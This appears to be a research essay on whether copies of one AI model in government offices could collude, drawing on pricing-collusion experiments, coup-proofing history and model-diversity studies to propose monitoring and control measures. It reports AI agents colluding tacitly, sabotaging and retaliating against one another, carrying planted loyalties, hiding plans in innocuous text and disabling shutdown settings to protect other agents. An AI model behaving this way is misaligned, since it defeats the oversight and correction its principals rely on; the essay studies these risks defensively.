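High prices and matching price changes don't prove that an agent would punish a competitor for undercutting it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and comparing what its competitor does in the two versions. Both versions use the same random draws, so with most of the models almost any difference comes from the cut. If both agents were charging 1.81 and the cut is to 1.63, a competitor that drops to 1.63 in the next round has matched it in full. Even without collusion, a firm that cares only about the current round's profit would match 29% to 44% of a cut.

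Tran and Yu trained a small model against two kinds of opponent. One always copied the model's last price, and the other often undercut it. After either kind of training, two copies of the model playing each other could settle on prices at twice their costs and earn about one and a half times the competitive profit, so their prices and profits looked the same. The difference appeared when one seller cut its price by 10%. Copies trained against the imitator ignored the cut, which made it profitable. Copies trained against the undercutter matched it, so the seller that cut its price lost money, although this held in only four of nine training runs.

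The test also weakens some of the earlier evidence. Tran and Yu told a model to care only about the current round, which removed any reason to punish its competitor. Its prices still followed the competitor's, a pattern Fish and colleagues had read as a sign of punishment. Of nine models given only a prompt, just one, GPT-5.2, clearly punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars in up to 16% of their responses but never started one. Many seemed to follow crude rules. When the researchers multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which changes nothing important about the market, prices moved relative to the competitive and monopoly levels in six of seven cases.

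These markets are simple, and a test that cuts the price for only one round would miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. Even so, studies that measure only prices or profits probably overstate how often language models collude in the strict sense.

### Testing the two reviewers

An office can run similar tests on its own copies by changing what one copy believes about the others. This should change the copy's decisions only if the copies are coordinating, because copies that are merely similar don't take each other into account.

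| Change | If the copies are merely similar | If they coordinate tacitly |
|---|---|---|
| Tell both that agreeing no longer affects how the office rates them | Joint approval stays near 89% | Joint approval falls |
| Remove a cue, such as a supplier's reference code, from one copy's files and tell the other copy | The copy that still sees the cue decides as before | That copy stops relying on the cue |
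| Tell a copy that no one else will review the file | It decides as before | It becomes stricter or more lenient |

The reward test resembles an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues that rewarded matching, differing or neither. Removing the cue from both copies' files would be less informative, because agreement could fall whether the copies used the cue out of habit or as a focal point. In the last test, the office should keep the task as important as before, because a copy that thinks its answer doesn't matter might read less carefully and decide differently for that reason.

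The office also needs enough files. If joint approval fell from 89% to 85%, the office could not distinguish the fall from chance by comparing two separate sets of 100 files, because the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 percentage points. With 1,000 files in each set, it would be about 1.5 points, and the fall would be fairly clear. A copy can review 1,000 files under each set of conditions in a day, with no memory of the earlier reviews, which a human auditor could not do.

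All these tests could class copies with a planted loyalty as merely similar, because each copy favours the same beneficiary whatever it believes about the other copies. To detect the loyalty, the office would have to swap the names of suppliers in otherwise identical files and see who gains. A copy that recognises a test could also behave better than usual, so the office should use realistic files.

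### Does intent matter if the harm is the same?

A supplier that unfairly loses a contract is harmed just as much whether or not the copies intended it, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the copies share a blind spot, the office awarding the contract needs a reviewer with different weaknesses. If they are protecting each other, the office should change whatever gives them a reason to do so.

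Lawyers in the United States disagree about how much intent should matter. Mealey's *Hotel Pricing Amici Warn Antitrust Law Must Keep Up With AI* (2025) reported that two groups supporting the hotel guests urged judges to consider the effect on prices instead of applying tests built around human behaviour. One was the American Antitrust Institute. Its senior counsel, David Fisher, argues in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* (2026) that courts still treat tacit collusion as unlikely even though algorithms have made it easier. But prices also move together when costs change, so courts that judge by effects could punish honest firms for using a popular tool.

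Glad would still require an agreement but would infer it from what people knew. If two competitors give a model private data, each knowing that its data will shape the advice the other receives, they may have agreed through the model. Glad notes that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so an ordinary model could link competitors in this way. On this view, people show intent by choosing to contribute to the system and rely on it, and they cannot defend themselves by blaming the model.

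That approach works less well when nobody knew about the collusion. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who ask a chatbot whether it would collude, receive a sincere-sounding no, and end up with collusive prices anyway. The remedies authorities have used so far would not help these merchants' customers. Under a November 2025 settlement, RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, may use only rental data at least 12 months old and must accept a monitor. Such terms restrict what competitors learn from each other through the software, but copies that share weights can behave alike without learning anything from each other.

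Liability could fall on the organisation that uses the model, the company that adapted it or the developer. Reed and colleagues would hold the organisation using it primarily responsible, since it chose to delegate the work, but give the others a share that reflects what they knew and could have prevented. They point out that responsibility for a human agent or a machine normally depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, but an autonomous agent's actions are often unforeseeable. *The Mills Review* recognises the same gap for British financial firms.

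The party that starts the harm may also not be the one that profits. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise prices, while DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned the most. A rule that punished whoever raised prices would therefore miss the main beneficiary, but punishing the top earner instead would penalize a firm that had charged less.

These rules would be even harder to apply to the five offices. The offices don't compete, so a ban on agreements between competitors would not cover them. Each head of office could answer for one set of decisions, but none would have known about the pattern across all five. The developer might have gained the most without taking part in any decision, but it is also best placed to test the model for a shared leaning before any office uses it.

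## Do the methods that prevent coups work against copies?

Liability rules and statistical tests deal with decisions copies have already made. Rulers who fear their own armies need protection in advance, and many have organised their forces so that a coup is hard to start or likely to fail. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. Some of its methods rely on things copies lack, such as families and careers, while others would be easier to use on software than on soldiers.

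### Five measures in three countries

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970, Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, and both still ruled in 1999. Their governments and the Saudi monarchy used the same five measures to prevent coups.

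| Measure | Saudi Arabia | Iraq | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special loyalties | Royal family and allied tribes | Saddam's relatives and others from Tikrit, his home town | Alawites, a religious minority |
| Parallel force | National Guard | Republican Guard | Defence Companies, Special Forces and Republican Guard |
| Overlapping security agencies | Interior ministry, National Guard and religious police | Several agencies, including one for the army | Separate civilian, army and air force services |
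| Technical training | Cadet academies and staff colleges | The same | The same |
| Money | Oil revenue | Oil revenue | Import licences and tolerated smuggling |

Few people have special loyalties to a ruler. In Syria, for example, Alawites made up 12% of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been about 14 Alawite personnel per thousand Syrians. The United States has about two uniformed police officers per thousand people, but keeping order in a conflict like Northern Ireland's can take as many as 20 security personnel per thousand. A ruler therefore has to save trusted people for the posts that matter most in a coup and recruit more widely for the rest.

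To prevent a coup, a parallel force has to be near the capital, carry the same weapons as the army and answer to the ruler through a separate chain of command, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia stationed its army near the borders and placed National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital.

In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, the Iraqi regime's only security chief, nearly took power despite poor organisation and little political support. The regime responded by creating more security agencies. When several agencies watch the army and one another, and each reports directly to the ruler, no single chief can keep information from the ruler.

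Quinlivan argues that training officers well helps prevent coups, because skilled officers know how much force a coup needs and will want more units on their side before they try. Each extra unit means more messages between plotters and a greater chance of discovery. The regime pays for these measures and also buys support from groups outside its inner circle.

### Does a second force stop coups?

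All three governments had survived, so their history can't show whether coup-proofing was the reason. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), the political scientist Erica De Bruin criticizes many earlier studies for this problem. She tested one measure, counterbalancing, on rulers who fell as well as those who survived. Counterbalancing sets a separate force beside the regular army so that each can resist the other. De Bruin (2021) compiled data on 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010.

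*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with other security forces. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

A second force might defeat a coup by making plotting harder, since officers from separate forces rarely meet and would attract notice if they started to. It could also contain soldiers with a reason to fight back. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found that soldiers' willingness to fight back mattered much more than the difficulty of plotting. A new ruler is likely to disband or demote a guard that protected the old one, and its members have little reason to believe a plotter who promises otherwise.

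The joining threshold worked out earlier, *C*/(*B* + *C*), supports the same conclusion. An officer in the guard may gain nothing from a successful coup, which would make *B* zero and his threshold 100%. If he would also lose his post, he has a reason to resist the coup as well as not to join it.

New forces can provoke coup attempts because regular soldiers resent them. In De Bruin's data, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Ghana doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because Kwame Nkrumah had created a presidential guard before the army overthrew him in 1966.

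De Bruin accepts that the causation might run the other way, with rulers creating new forces because they already expect a coup. Sudduth (2023), in *Replication Data for: Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, provides some evidence against this, reporting that leaders do less coup-proofing as their risk of a coup rises because the measures could prompt the army to act. But Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found that dictators were moderately more likely to add counterweights after a failed coup. Since another attempt may well follow a failed one, reverse causation remains possible.

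Other researchers are more sceptical about coup-proofing in general. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. It found that coup-proofing ended runs of successive coups and kept rulers in power longer, but the risk that a ruler would fall to a coup stayed constant during those longer reigns. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, reviewing De Bruin's book, wrote that his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing's power to prevent coups. He would also like to see whether her finding on coup success holds with other measures of counterbalancing. The best-supported claim is therefore only that a separate force makes a coup more likely to fail once it has begun.

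### Weaker armies and dangerous guards

This protection makes armies less effective in war. Egypt and Syria each received several hundred modern Soviet tanks shortly before their 1973 war with Israel. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack, while Syria gave them to its guards and reserve divisions and had to use them in desperate attempts to break through after the first assault. Iraq's army chief of staff said that the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

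A second armed force can also turn a coup into a war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another attempt in 1965 led to civil war. De Bruin finds that few coup attempts escalate to civil war, but that armed counterweights make escalation more likely.

The deepest problem is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In Syria, Asad had put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defence Companies, which had four brigades by 1982. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect Rifaat of wanting his job. He moved the Special Forces and the Republican Guard into Damascus in February 1984, Rifaat sent in his own brigades in March, and the standoff ended only when the brothers met face to face. Asad kept power because he had other forces to counter the one he trusted most.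 Iraq later formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the regime from the regular Republican Guard.

Niger's presidential guard has shown both sides of the dilemma in three years. In July 2023 it detained the president it was supposed to protect (People and Power, 2023, *Nigerien President Mohamed Bazoum Detained by Presidential Guard*), and its commander, General Tchiani, took over the country. In August 2026 it fought for Tchiani and pushed mutinous soldiers back from the palace (Ehigiator, 2026, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*). In Benin in December 2025, the Republican Guard also fought a mutiny, but the mutineers' leader had belonged to the president's own protection detail, according to the German broadcaster DW.

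*The Guardianship Dilemma* (Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev, 2015) argues that the logic is less strict than it looks, because an army that overthrows its government during a conflict has to face the enemy itself. A simplified example shows how this can keep an army loyal. Suppose the army has a strength of 100, the enemy has a strength of 20, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total. A loyal army is paid 4 if it wins, so loyalty is worth 4 × 100/120, or about 3.3. A coup succeeds half the time and is worth 10 if the army then beats the enemy, but fighting at home reduces the army's strength to 60. The coup is worth 0.5 × 10 × 60/80, or 3.75, so the army does better by rebelling. If the enemy's strength is 200 instead, loyalty is worth about 1.3 and a coup about 1.2, so the army does better by staying loyal.

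On this account, the danger of a coup comes from disagreement about how strong an enemy is. A ruler who fears a strong enemy may build a large army and count on its loyalty, while the army's officers, who think the enemy is weak, see little to lose by taking over.

### A second unit with the same weights

Suppose the purchasing office in the hypothetical government sets up a second copy of its model to check the first one's scores. A presidential guard resists a coup mainly because its members could lose their posts and pensions, but the second copy has neither to lose if the first gains control over contracts. If the two share an aim, from training or from someone who planted it, the second even has a reason to help the first. Keeping officers from meeting also stops them from agreeing on a plan. This less important mechanism is weaker against copies, because copies with similar inputs may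 choose the same thing without meeting.

Copies with the same weights can still oppose each other, though. When Anthropic gave three copies of one model conflicting tasks, the copies soon began to sabotage each other. An office could use this by giving a second copy the task of finding faults in the first one's work. This might catch a copy that is careless or too eager to finish its task. It would help much less against a loyalty planted in the model, which both copies would have, or a fault that neither can detect. A checker that runs on a different model might avoid both problems.

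The rivalry could also do harm, because a copy that keeps losing arguments to a checker might retaliate, as Anthropic's copies did. This loosely resembles the resentment that new forces cause in an army. The office can limit the damage by preventing either copy from changing the other's files or access.

Overlapping agencies have a similar problem. If five monitoring agents use one model, read the same logs and report through one system, they resemble Kzar's single agency more than the group of agencies that replaced it. Separate logs and separate reporting lines to the principal would help, because one agent could no longer mislead all the others by altering a single record, but these changes would not give the agents different judgement.

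*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, applies the term coup-proofing to AI. It proposes "watchdog" agents that are rewarded for proving that other agents or fellow watchdogs have misbehaved, and penalized for unfounded accusations. This works only if people can check the accusations and the watchdogs would not do better by conspiring with the agents they watch. To prevent such a conspiracy, *Safety Cases* suggests training the systems to have unrelated goals and ensuring that serious harm would require many of them to cooperate. Copies of one model would not have unrelated goals if those goals come from their shared training. In the Hugging Face attack, no agent is known to have warned a human, although nobody had offered the agents a reward for doing so.

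### Loyal people and trained restraint

Special loyalties are hard to reproduce in software. A head of office could ask for a version of the model trained to serve that office above all else, but this would take the same techniques as training in a secret loyalty, and the office would have trouble confirming whom the model actually served. Keeping trusted people in a few critical posts, such as those that release payments or grant system access, is a closer equivalent.

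Quinlivan's arithmetic about scarce loyalists then applies to the staff who check decisions. If a purchasing office makes 1,000 decisions a day and has five people who can each check 20, they can check a tenth of the decisions. They would do better to check the 50 largest contracts and spend the rest of their time on a random sample of the others.

Technical training may affect copies and officers in opposite ways. Like a trained officer, a more capable model might be better at judging when a plan is too risky. But it would also recognise a good opportunity, and it could predict in detail what other copies would do, without the extra messages that give human plotters away.

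Professional armies have norms as well as technical skill. In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a November 2020 Hamilton College interview, De Bruin said she did not expect the US military to support an illegal seizure of power, because its members had internalised a norm against interfering in politics. Such a norm protects the constitution rather than the ruler, so rulers such as Saddam could hardly rely on it. Developers can try to train this kind of restraint into a model, and some models do hold back when told to. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never colluded in Tan and colleagues' quiz when a rule forbade it. One round of training reaches every copy, whereas an army has to teach each new class of cadets. However, if the training fails in some unusual situation, every copy in that situation may fail together.

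### Pay, rank and fear

Rulers also keep officers loyal with good salaries and the threat of execution. Whether anything similar would move an AI agent depends on what the agent wants. *Safety Cases* sets out the condition. Let *d* be the value that the agent places on the result of behaving well, *g* the value of getting away with misconduct, *c* the value of the outcome if somebody catches it, and *P* the chance of that happening. The agent should behave well if

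*d* > (1 − *P*)*g* + *Pc*.

Suppose a developer has trained an agent to care only about its next score, which ranges from 0 to 1. It gets 0.9 for ordinary good behaviour and 0 if the developer catches it misbehaving. Even if successful misconduct would earn a perfect score, the agent should behave as long as the chance of detection is above 10%. Now suppose the agent wants something else, such as lasting control over a budget, and values that at 100 on the same scale. The developer would have to catch it more than 99.1% of the time to deter it.

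Nobody can yet read a model's preferences from its weights, so an office won't know which of these cases applies. For this reason, *Safety Cases* rates arguments from incentives as moderately strong at best. Some agents may not have stable preferences, and the calculation wouldn't apply to them.

Punishment is also hard to use against copies. An officer who joins a failed coup may lose his life, but a copy that shares an aim with others may lose nothing it values when an office shuts it down, because the others can keep pursuing that aim. Several agents in the Hugging Face attack put their own runs at risk for the group, mostly when they already expected to fail. The penalty most likely to matter to copies with a shared aim would be withdrawing their model from every office, but that threat isn't credible if the offices can't work without the model.

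### Inspection and replacement

An office has a large advantage over Saddam or Asad because it can inspect its agents, whereas officers hide their opinions from a ruler they fear. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging and reviewing agents' messages to each other and their written reasoning. It also suggests telling an agent in some tests that monitoring is active and in others that it is not, with everything else the same, to see whether its behaviour changes.

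Inspection could miss a plan because an agent may not need to write it down to carry it out, as *Safety Cases* points out, or could hide it in harmless-looking text. Copies that coordinate tacitly leave no messages to read, so an inspector would also have to test what they do.

Copies are also less dangerous to replace than generals. A ruler who dismisses a popular general may trigger the coup he fears, but an office can cut off an agent's access in seconds. The office should still make sure that no agent can change these controls, because models in experiments have disabled shutdown settings to protect other agents.

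The hard part of rotating AI agents is replacing one with something different. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends rotation, for instance by retraining agents, changing their model versions or assigning them new partners. When an army moves an officer to another garrison, it separates him from his friends and puts a different person in his old post. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy of the same model puts the same weights back in the post, so a tendency from training or a planted loyalty would survive any number of replacements.

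Sudduth found that the leaders most at risk of a coup are the ones who hesitate to act, and an office that already depends on an agent could be in a similar position. Checks would be much easier to set up while people still do part of the work. Kyzym found that dictators reorganise their forces after a failed coup. A public failure by an AI supplier may give offices a similar opportunity to demand terms that the supplier would otherwise refuse.

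Offices can also ease the guardianship dilemma in a way that rulers can't. Tanks that can defend a palace can also attack it, but a copy that audits payments can be given the power to delay them but not to make them. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, draw this lesson from counterbalancing. They propose keeping ordinary operations connected while giving simple, independent components the narrow powers to verify what a system is doing, revoke its authority and restore control. A simple component has less room for aims of its own, and engineers can check it far more thoroughly than they can check a language model.

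### Who would hold the counterweights?

Coup-proofing protects whoever is in power, and it works no better for a good ruler than for a bad one. It helped Saddam Hussein survive a lost war and a large uprising in 1991. Iraq's secret police stayed loyal partly because they had joined in the regime's crimes and could not expect mercy from anyone who replaced it. An elected government might use some of the same measures against a military plot.

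AI counterweights would have the same property. A network of monitoring agents that obeyed one person could stop copies from gaining power and also stop officials from refusing an illegal order. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their systems internally, shares Forethought's concern that a few people with privileged access to very advanced AI could use it to stage a coup. Sahoo and Shenk note that a group of agents can remain fully under the control of a faction or a supplier after the lawful authority has lost control of them, so proof that somebody can switch the agents off is not enough.

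Control over the monitoring therefore has to be divided in the same way as the five offices. If the finance minister ran the agents that watch all five copies, the auditor would answer to parliament in law but depend on the minister to learn whether its own copy was reliable. Parliament, the civil service commission and the regulator's board would each need monitoring that the minister could not alter or switch off.

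Whoever supplies a counterweight also gains power. PBS's *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* reports that during the fighting in August 2026, the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard, and it was unclear who was in control until Russian forces stepped in. The guard and other loyal units also played a large part, but DW concluded that the mutiny exposed junta leader Tchiani's dependence on a foreign armed partner. An office that can monitor its copies only with tools from the model's developer depends on that developer in much the same way, and those tools would be least reliable if the developer were the one gaining power.

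## Does using several different models help?

An office can run its checker on a different developer's model, which might not share the first model's blind spots or any loyalty planted in it. Mixing models reduces coordination in experiments, but models from different developers are more alike than their different brands might lead people to expect.

### Why mixed groups match less often

Tan and colleagues put copies of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, in the same wiki quiz, where copies can share answers only if they choose the same page title. Gemma's copies added "Construction Employment Share" to the state's name 76% of the time, while Qwen's copies did so about 3% of the time. Qwen's copies most often added "construction occupation share" (51% of the time), which Gemma's copies never used.

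As a result, two Qwen copies pick the same title with probability 0.30 and two Gemma copies with probability 0.64, but one of each with probability only 0.054. Suppose a share *x* of a large group runs on Gemma. Two copies drawn at random are both Gemma with probability *x*², both Qwen with probability (1 − *x*)², and one of each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The chance that they match is

0.64*x*² + 0.30(1 − *x*)² + 0.054 × 2*x*(1 − *x*).

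In an even mix of two models, the overall match rate is 0.262, with 0.160 and 0.075 coming from pairs of the same model and 0.027 from mixed pairs. The average for the two single-model groups is 0.47. The mix matches less often because half of its pairs contain one copy of each model, and those pairs hardly ever match.

A mix can never match more often than the weighted average of its single-model groups. Let *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* be the probabilities that the two models choose title *i*. Subtracting the mix's chance of matching from the weighted average leaves

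*x*(1 − *x*)(Σ*pᵢ*² + Σ*qᵢ*² − 2Σ*pᵢqᵢ*) = *x*(1 − *x*) Σ(*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)².

A sum of squares can't be negative. The gap is zero only if the group contains a single model or both models choose each title equally often.

However, copies in a mix of two models can still match more often than copies of the less coordinated model alone. If three quarters of the copies run on Gemma and the rest on Qwen, two random copies match with probability 0.40, compared with 0.30 if all of them run on Qwen. An institution that replaced most of its Qwen copies with Gemma to add variety would make matches more likely.

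### What happened to collusion

All 11 mixes of the two models colluded less than the weighted average. The table shows how often copies in the even mixes colluded when they had the chance.

| Copies in the group | Even mix | Average of the two models | Qwen alone | Gemma alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.5% | 44.5% | 36.9% | 52.0% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 55.5% | 49.2% | 61.8% |
| 16 | 59.8% | 65.8% | 58.4% | 73.2% |

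The benefit shrinks as the group grows, and with 16 copies the mix colluded about as much as Qwen did alone. Tan and colleagues explain this by showing that each model's copies form their own community. In the mix of four Qwen and four Gemma copies, Qwen's used 39.8% of their chances and Gemma's used 49.8%, close to the rates for four copies of each model alone. Mixing therefore works like splitting one large group into two smaller ones. This helps if the new groups are too small to coordinate well, but a government that split 10,000 agents evenly between two suppliers would still have two groups of 5,000.

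Mixing three models helps more than mixing two. When the researchers added Qwen3-4B, mixes of three models with 16 copies fell 9 to 16 points below the weighted average, compared with 2 to 8 points for mixes of two.

Having the same developer was a poor predictor of whether two models would match. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B come from the same company but matched only 2.7% of the time. Qwen3-32B matched Gemma, a Google model, 45% of the time and its own copies 36% of the time, but these two estimates are less certain because the Qwen3-32B copies wrote few titles.

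### How alike are different models?

On simpler questions, different models agree far more often than people do. In the naming task that Ballestero and colleagues used, two different models gave the same answer 36% of the time without a reward, compared with 14% for two people. These rates rose to 52% and 31% with a reward for matching, and fell to 8% and 4% with a reward for differing. When 14 of the models had to think thoroughly first, agreement between different models fell from 35% to 26%, much as it had for copies of one model.

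Longer texts show a similar pattern. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models in 13 languages and measured how similar their answers were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.857 for repeated answers from one model and 0.750 for answers from different models, so switching models adds more variety than asking the same one again. Even so, most pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people. Rewording the question adds little variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 42 models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, which fell only to 0.781 when the prompts were paraphrases of each other.

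Whether models make the same mistakes matters most to an auditor. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected from random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

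Shared errors sharply reduce the value of extra opinions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly agents' forecasting errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The figure was 0.679 for agents on the same model and 0.396 for agents on different models. If the correlation is *ρ*, then *n* agents are worth about

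*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Ten agents on one model are worth about 1.4, and ten on different models about 2.2. With a correlation of 0.396, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 2.5.

Suppose the purchasing copy wrongly passes one bad bid in ten and the auditor misses one in ten. If their mistakes have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss a bad bid is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. Assuming that errors in checking bids are as closely correlated as the forecasting errors above, this chance is 7.1% for copies of one model and 4.6% for different models, compared with 1% for independent reviewers. Changing the auditor's model would therefore prevent about a third of the joint failures, and an auditor whose errors were independent would prevent about six in seven.

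### Where the resemblance comes from

Different developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models learn the same facts, habits and errors. Developers also use similar methods to make models helpful. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) lists both as causes of similarity between models, along with the reuse of model-written text. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's output, which can pass on the original's mistakes even if the two share no weights.

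Other models are built from the same base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. A developer often trains one base model further to make several products. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces similar answers back to the base-model stage. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models from Meta, one of which could also read images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed, as expected if they came from related text models. Two suppliers that adapt the same base model could sell an audit office and a purchasing office nearly the same product under different names.

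Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for developer and design. Flawed tests could explain some of this, because good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions that all 37 of its models had answered "incorrectly" and found that models sometimes agreed because the test itself was wrong.

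### The price of a shared model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a simulation to estimate how much more money a financial firm would need in reserve if its AI agents shared a model. (Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity.) The reserve has to cover the agents' losses in 99% of cases. For a single agent, the firm would need $2,245. With 256 agents that fail independently, losses average out and the firm would need only $153 per agent. If all 256 run on one base model, it would need $782 per agent, about five times as much as when they fail independently.

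The difference depends on numbers that Nagaraj and Lee chose for illustration. They assume that an attack hits 3% of customer sessions. During an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, and the firm can undo less of the damage. Agents on one base model tend to come under attack together, with a correlation of 0.55, while attacks on the independent agents are uncorrelated. The capital figures leave out irreversible losses, such as a payment that nobody can recall. The capital for a fleet on several commercial models would probably fall between $153 and $782, because different models still share errors.

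A simpler example shows why adding agents can't remove the shared risk. Suppose a flaw in the base model shared by all of a firm's agents has a 0.5% chance of surfacing in any year and would cause a loss of 1,000 per agent. In the worst 1% of years, the average loss is 500 per agent, whether the firm has ten agents or ten thousand. If the firm splits its agents equally among ten models with independent flaws, that loss falls to about 111. Using several models therefore reduces losses in the worst years, but the average loss over all years stays at 5 per agent.

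Using different models can also stop an attack from spreading between agents. Suppose each compromised agent can reach four others, and the same trick works on half of them. Each compromise then leads to two more on average, and in Nagaraj and Lee's model of how attacks spread, a major outbreak would reach about 80% of a large fleet. If differences between the agents' models cut the trick's success rate to 20%, each compromise leads to only 0.8 more on average, and the outbreak dies out. Separating the fleet into isolated segments would also limit the damage, unless an attacker could enter several segments at once.

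### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Then, if one developer had planted a secret loyalty in its systems, those systems alone would not be enough for a coup. Rival developers' systems could also monitor each other. Forethought warns that several vendors offer little protection if they all use one developer's AI to design or run their products. A buyer would therefore need to know which base model each product uses and which models helped to build it.

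The most obvious objection to using several models is cost. Reid and colleagues note that organisations normally use one model for every agent because it makes maintenance easier and behaviour more predictable. An institution with five models has to test five sets of updates and train staff to recognise five sets of weaknesses. But most of the protection may come from one or two well-chosen differences, which would cost much less than giving every office its own supplier.

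There may also be too few good suppliers, since a handful of developers already serve most of the market. If the second-best model is much weaker, an office may lose more from its mistakes than it gains from variety. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used models to rank applicants. Employers did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest models from five different companies, even though the errors of a random selection of models were less alike. This suggests buying the best model from each of several developers instead of looking for an unusual one.

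An auditor that uses a different model can be considerably weaker and still be worth having. Suppose both offices share a model that misses 10% of bad bids. With the correlations used earlier, switching the auditor to a different model would reduce the number of bad bids that get past both offices, as long as the new auditor misses less than about 22% by itself. The new auditor might still raise more false alarms or write worse reports.

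Each extra supplier also gives an attacker another way in. If each of five models had an independent 2% chance of carrying a planted loyalty, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%, compared with 2% for a single shared model. But if purchasing and audit used different models, the chance that both were compromised would fall from 2% to 0.04%. Using several models therefore makes a complete breach much less likely, and the added risk of a small one is worth accepting if the offices can contain it.

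Agents on different models may also interfere with each other's work. Even copies of one model sabotaged each other when Anthropic gave them conflicting tasks, and different models may disagree more often about what a rule means. Staff would have to settle those disputes, but some disagreement is useful, because an auditor needs to object to the purchasing office's decisions at times.

Forethought acknowledges a broader argument for centralisation, that a single national AI project might race less, invest more in safety and protect its model weights better. That argument is about who should develop the most advanced models, so it matters much less to an audit office choosing among existing models.

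### Which offices should never share a model?

In the hypothetical government, the purchasing office and the auditor most need to use different models. The purchasing office commits public money, and if the auditor's model had the same weights, the purchasing model could easily predict what it would do, and both would likely miss the same faults.

The two models should also come from different developers. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. In some cases, the effect was especially large for models from the judge's own developer. A newer version of the purchasing office's model could therefore rate that model's work too highly when auditing it.

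The auditor also examines the budget and recruitment offices. With only two suppliers, the government could therefore use one supplier's model for the auditor and the other's for the purchasing, budget and recruitment offices. The regulator needs a different rule because it assesses the models themselves. It should never use a developer's model to judge that developer's products, so it would need access to models from at least two developers.

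Before signing a contract, the auditor could test each candidate model and the purchasing office's model on the same few hundred old files with known faults, then count the faults that both miss. Even a model from a rival developer might miss most of the faults that purchasing's model misses, just as Qwen3-32B and Gemma favored similar titles.

Giving the budget office and purchasing different models is less urgent. If each model slightly favoured its own developer, the gains would be split between two companies, which is better than concentrating them in one. But if both models favoured automated services in general, money would still move from staff posts to those services every year. An auditor running on a third model with the same preference might not flag the shift, so the government would still need people who can judge whether the work should be automated.

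## Which rules inside an institution limit what copies can gain?

Using different models makes shared mistakes rarer, but each copy can still use whatever access its office gives it. Institutions have long used internal rules to limit what any one employee can gain, and economists have tested whether several of these rules reduce bribery and theft. Many of the rules depend on people being different from each other or having something to lose, so they may work less well on copies.

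### Second signatures and separate duties

Under the four-eyes principle, two officials must approve a decision. If each would accept a corrupt deal 25% of the time and they decide independently, both would accept it only about 6% of the time.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the rule that two officials must approve a decision, using 192 people. One player could send a bribe to an official, who could either keep it and do nothing or do a favour in return. The favour was worth 16 to the briber but cost the official 4 and the public 24. Single officials completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs completed it 47% of the time, or 42% if they had to split the bribe, even though either official could veto the deal.

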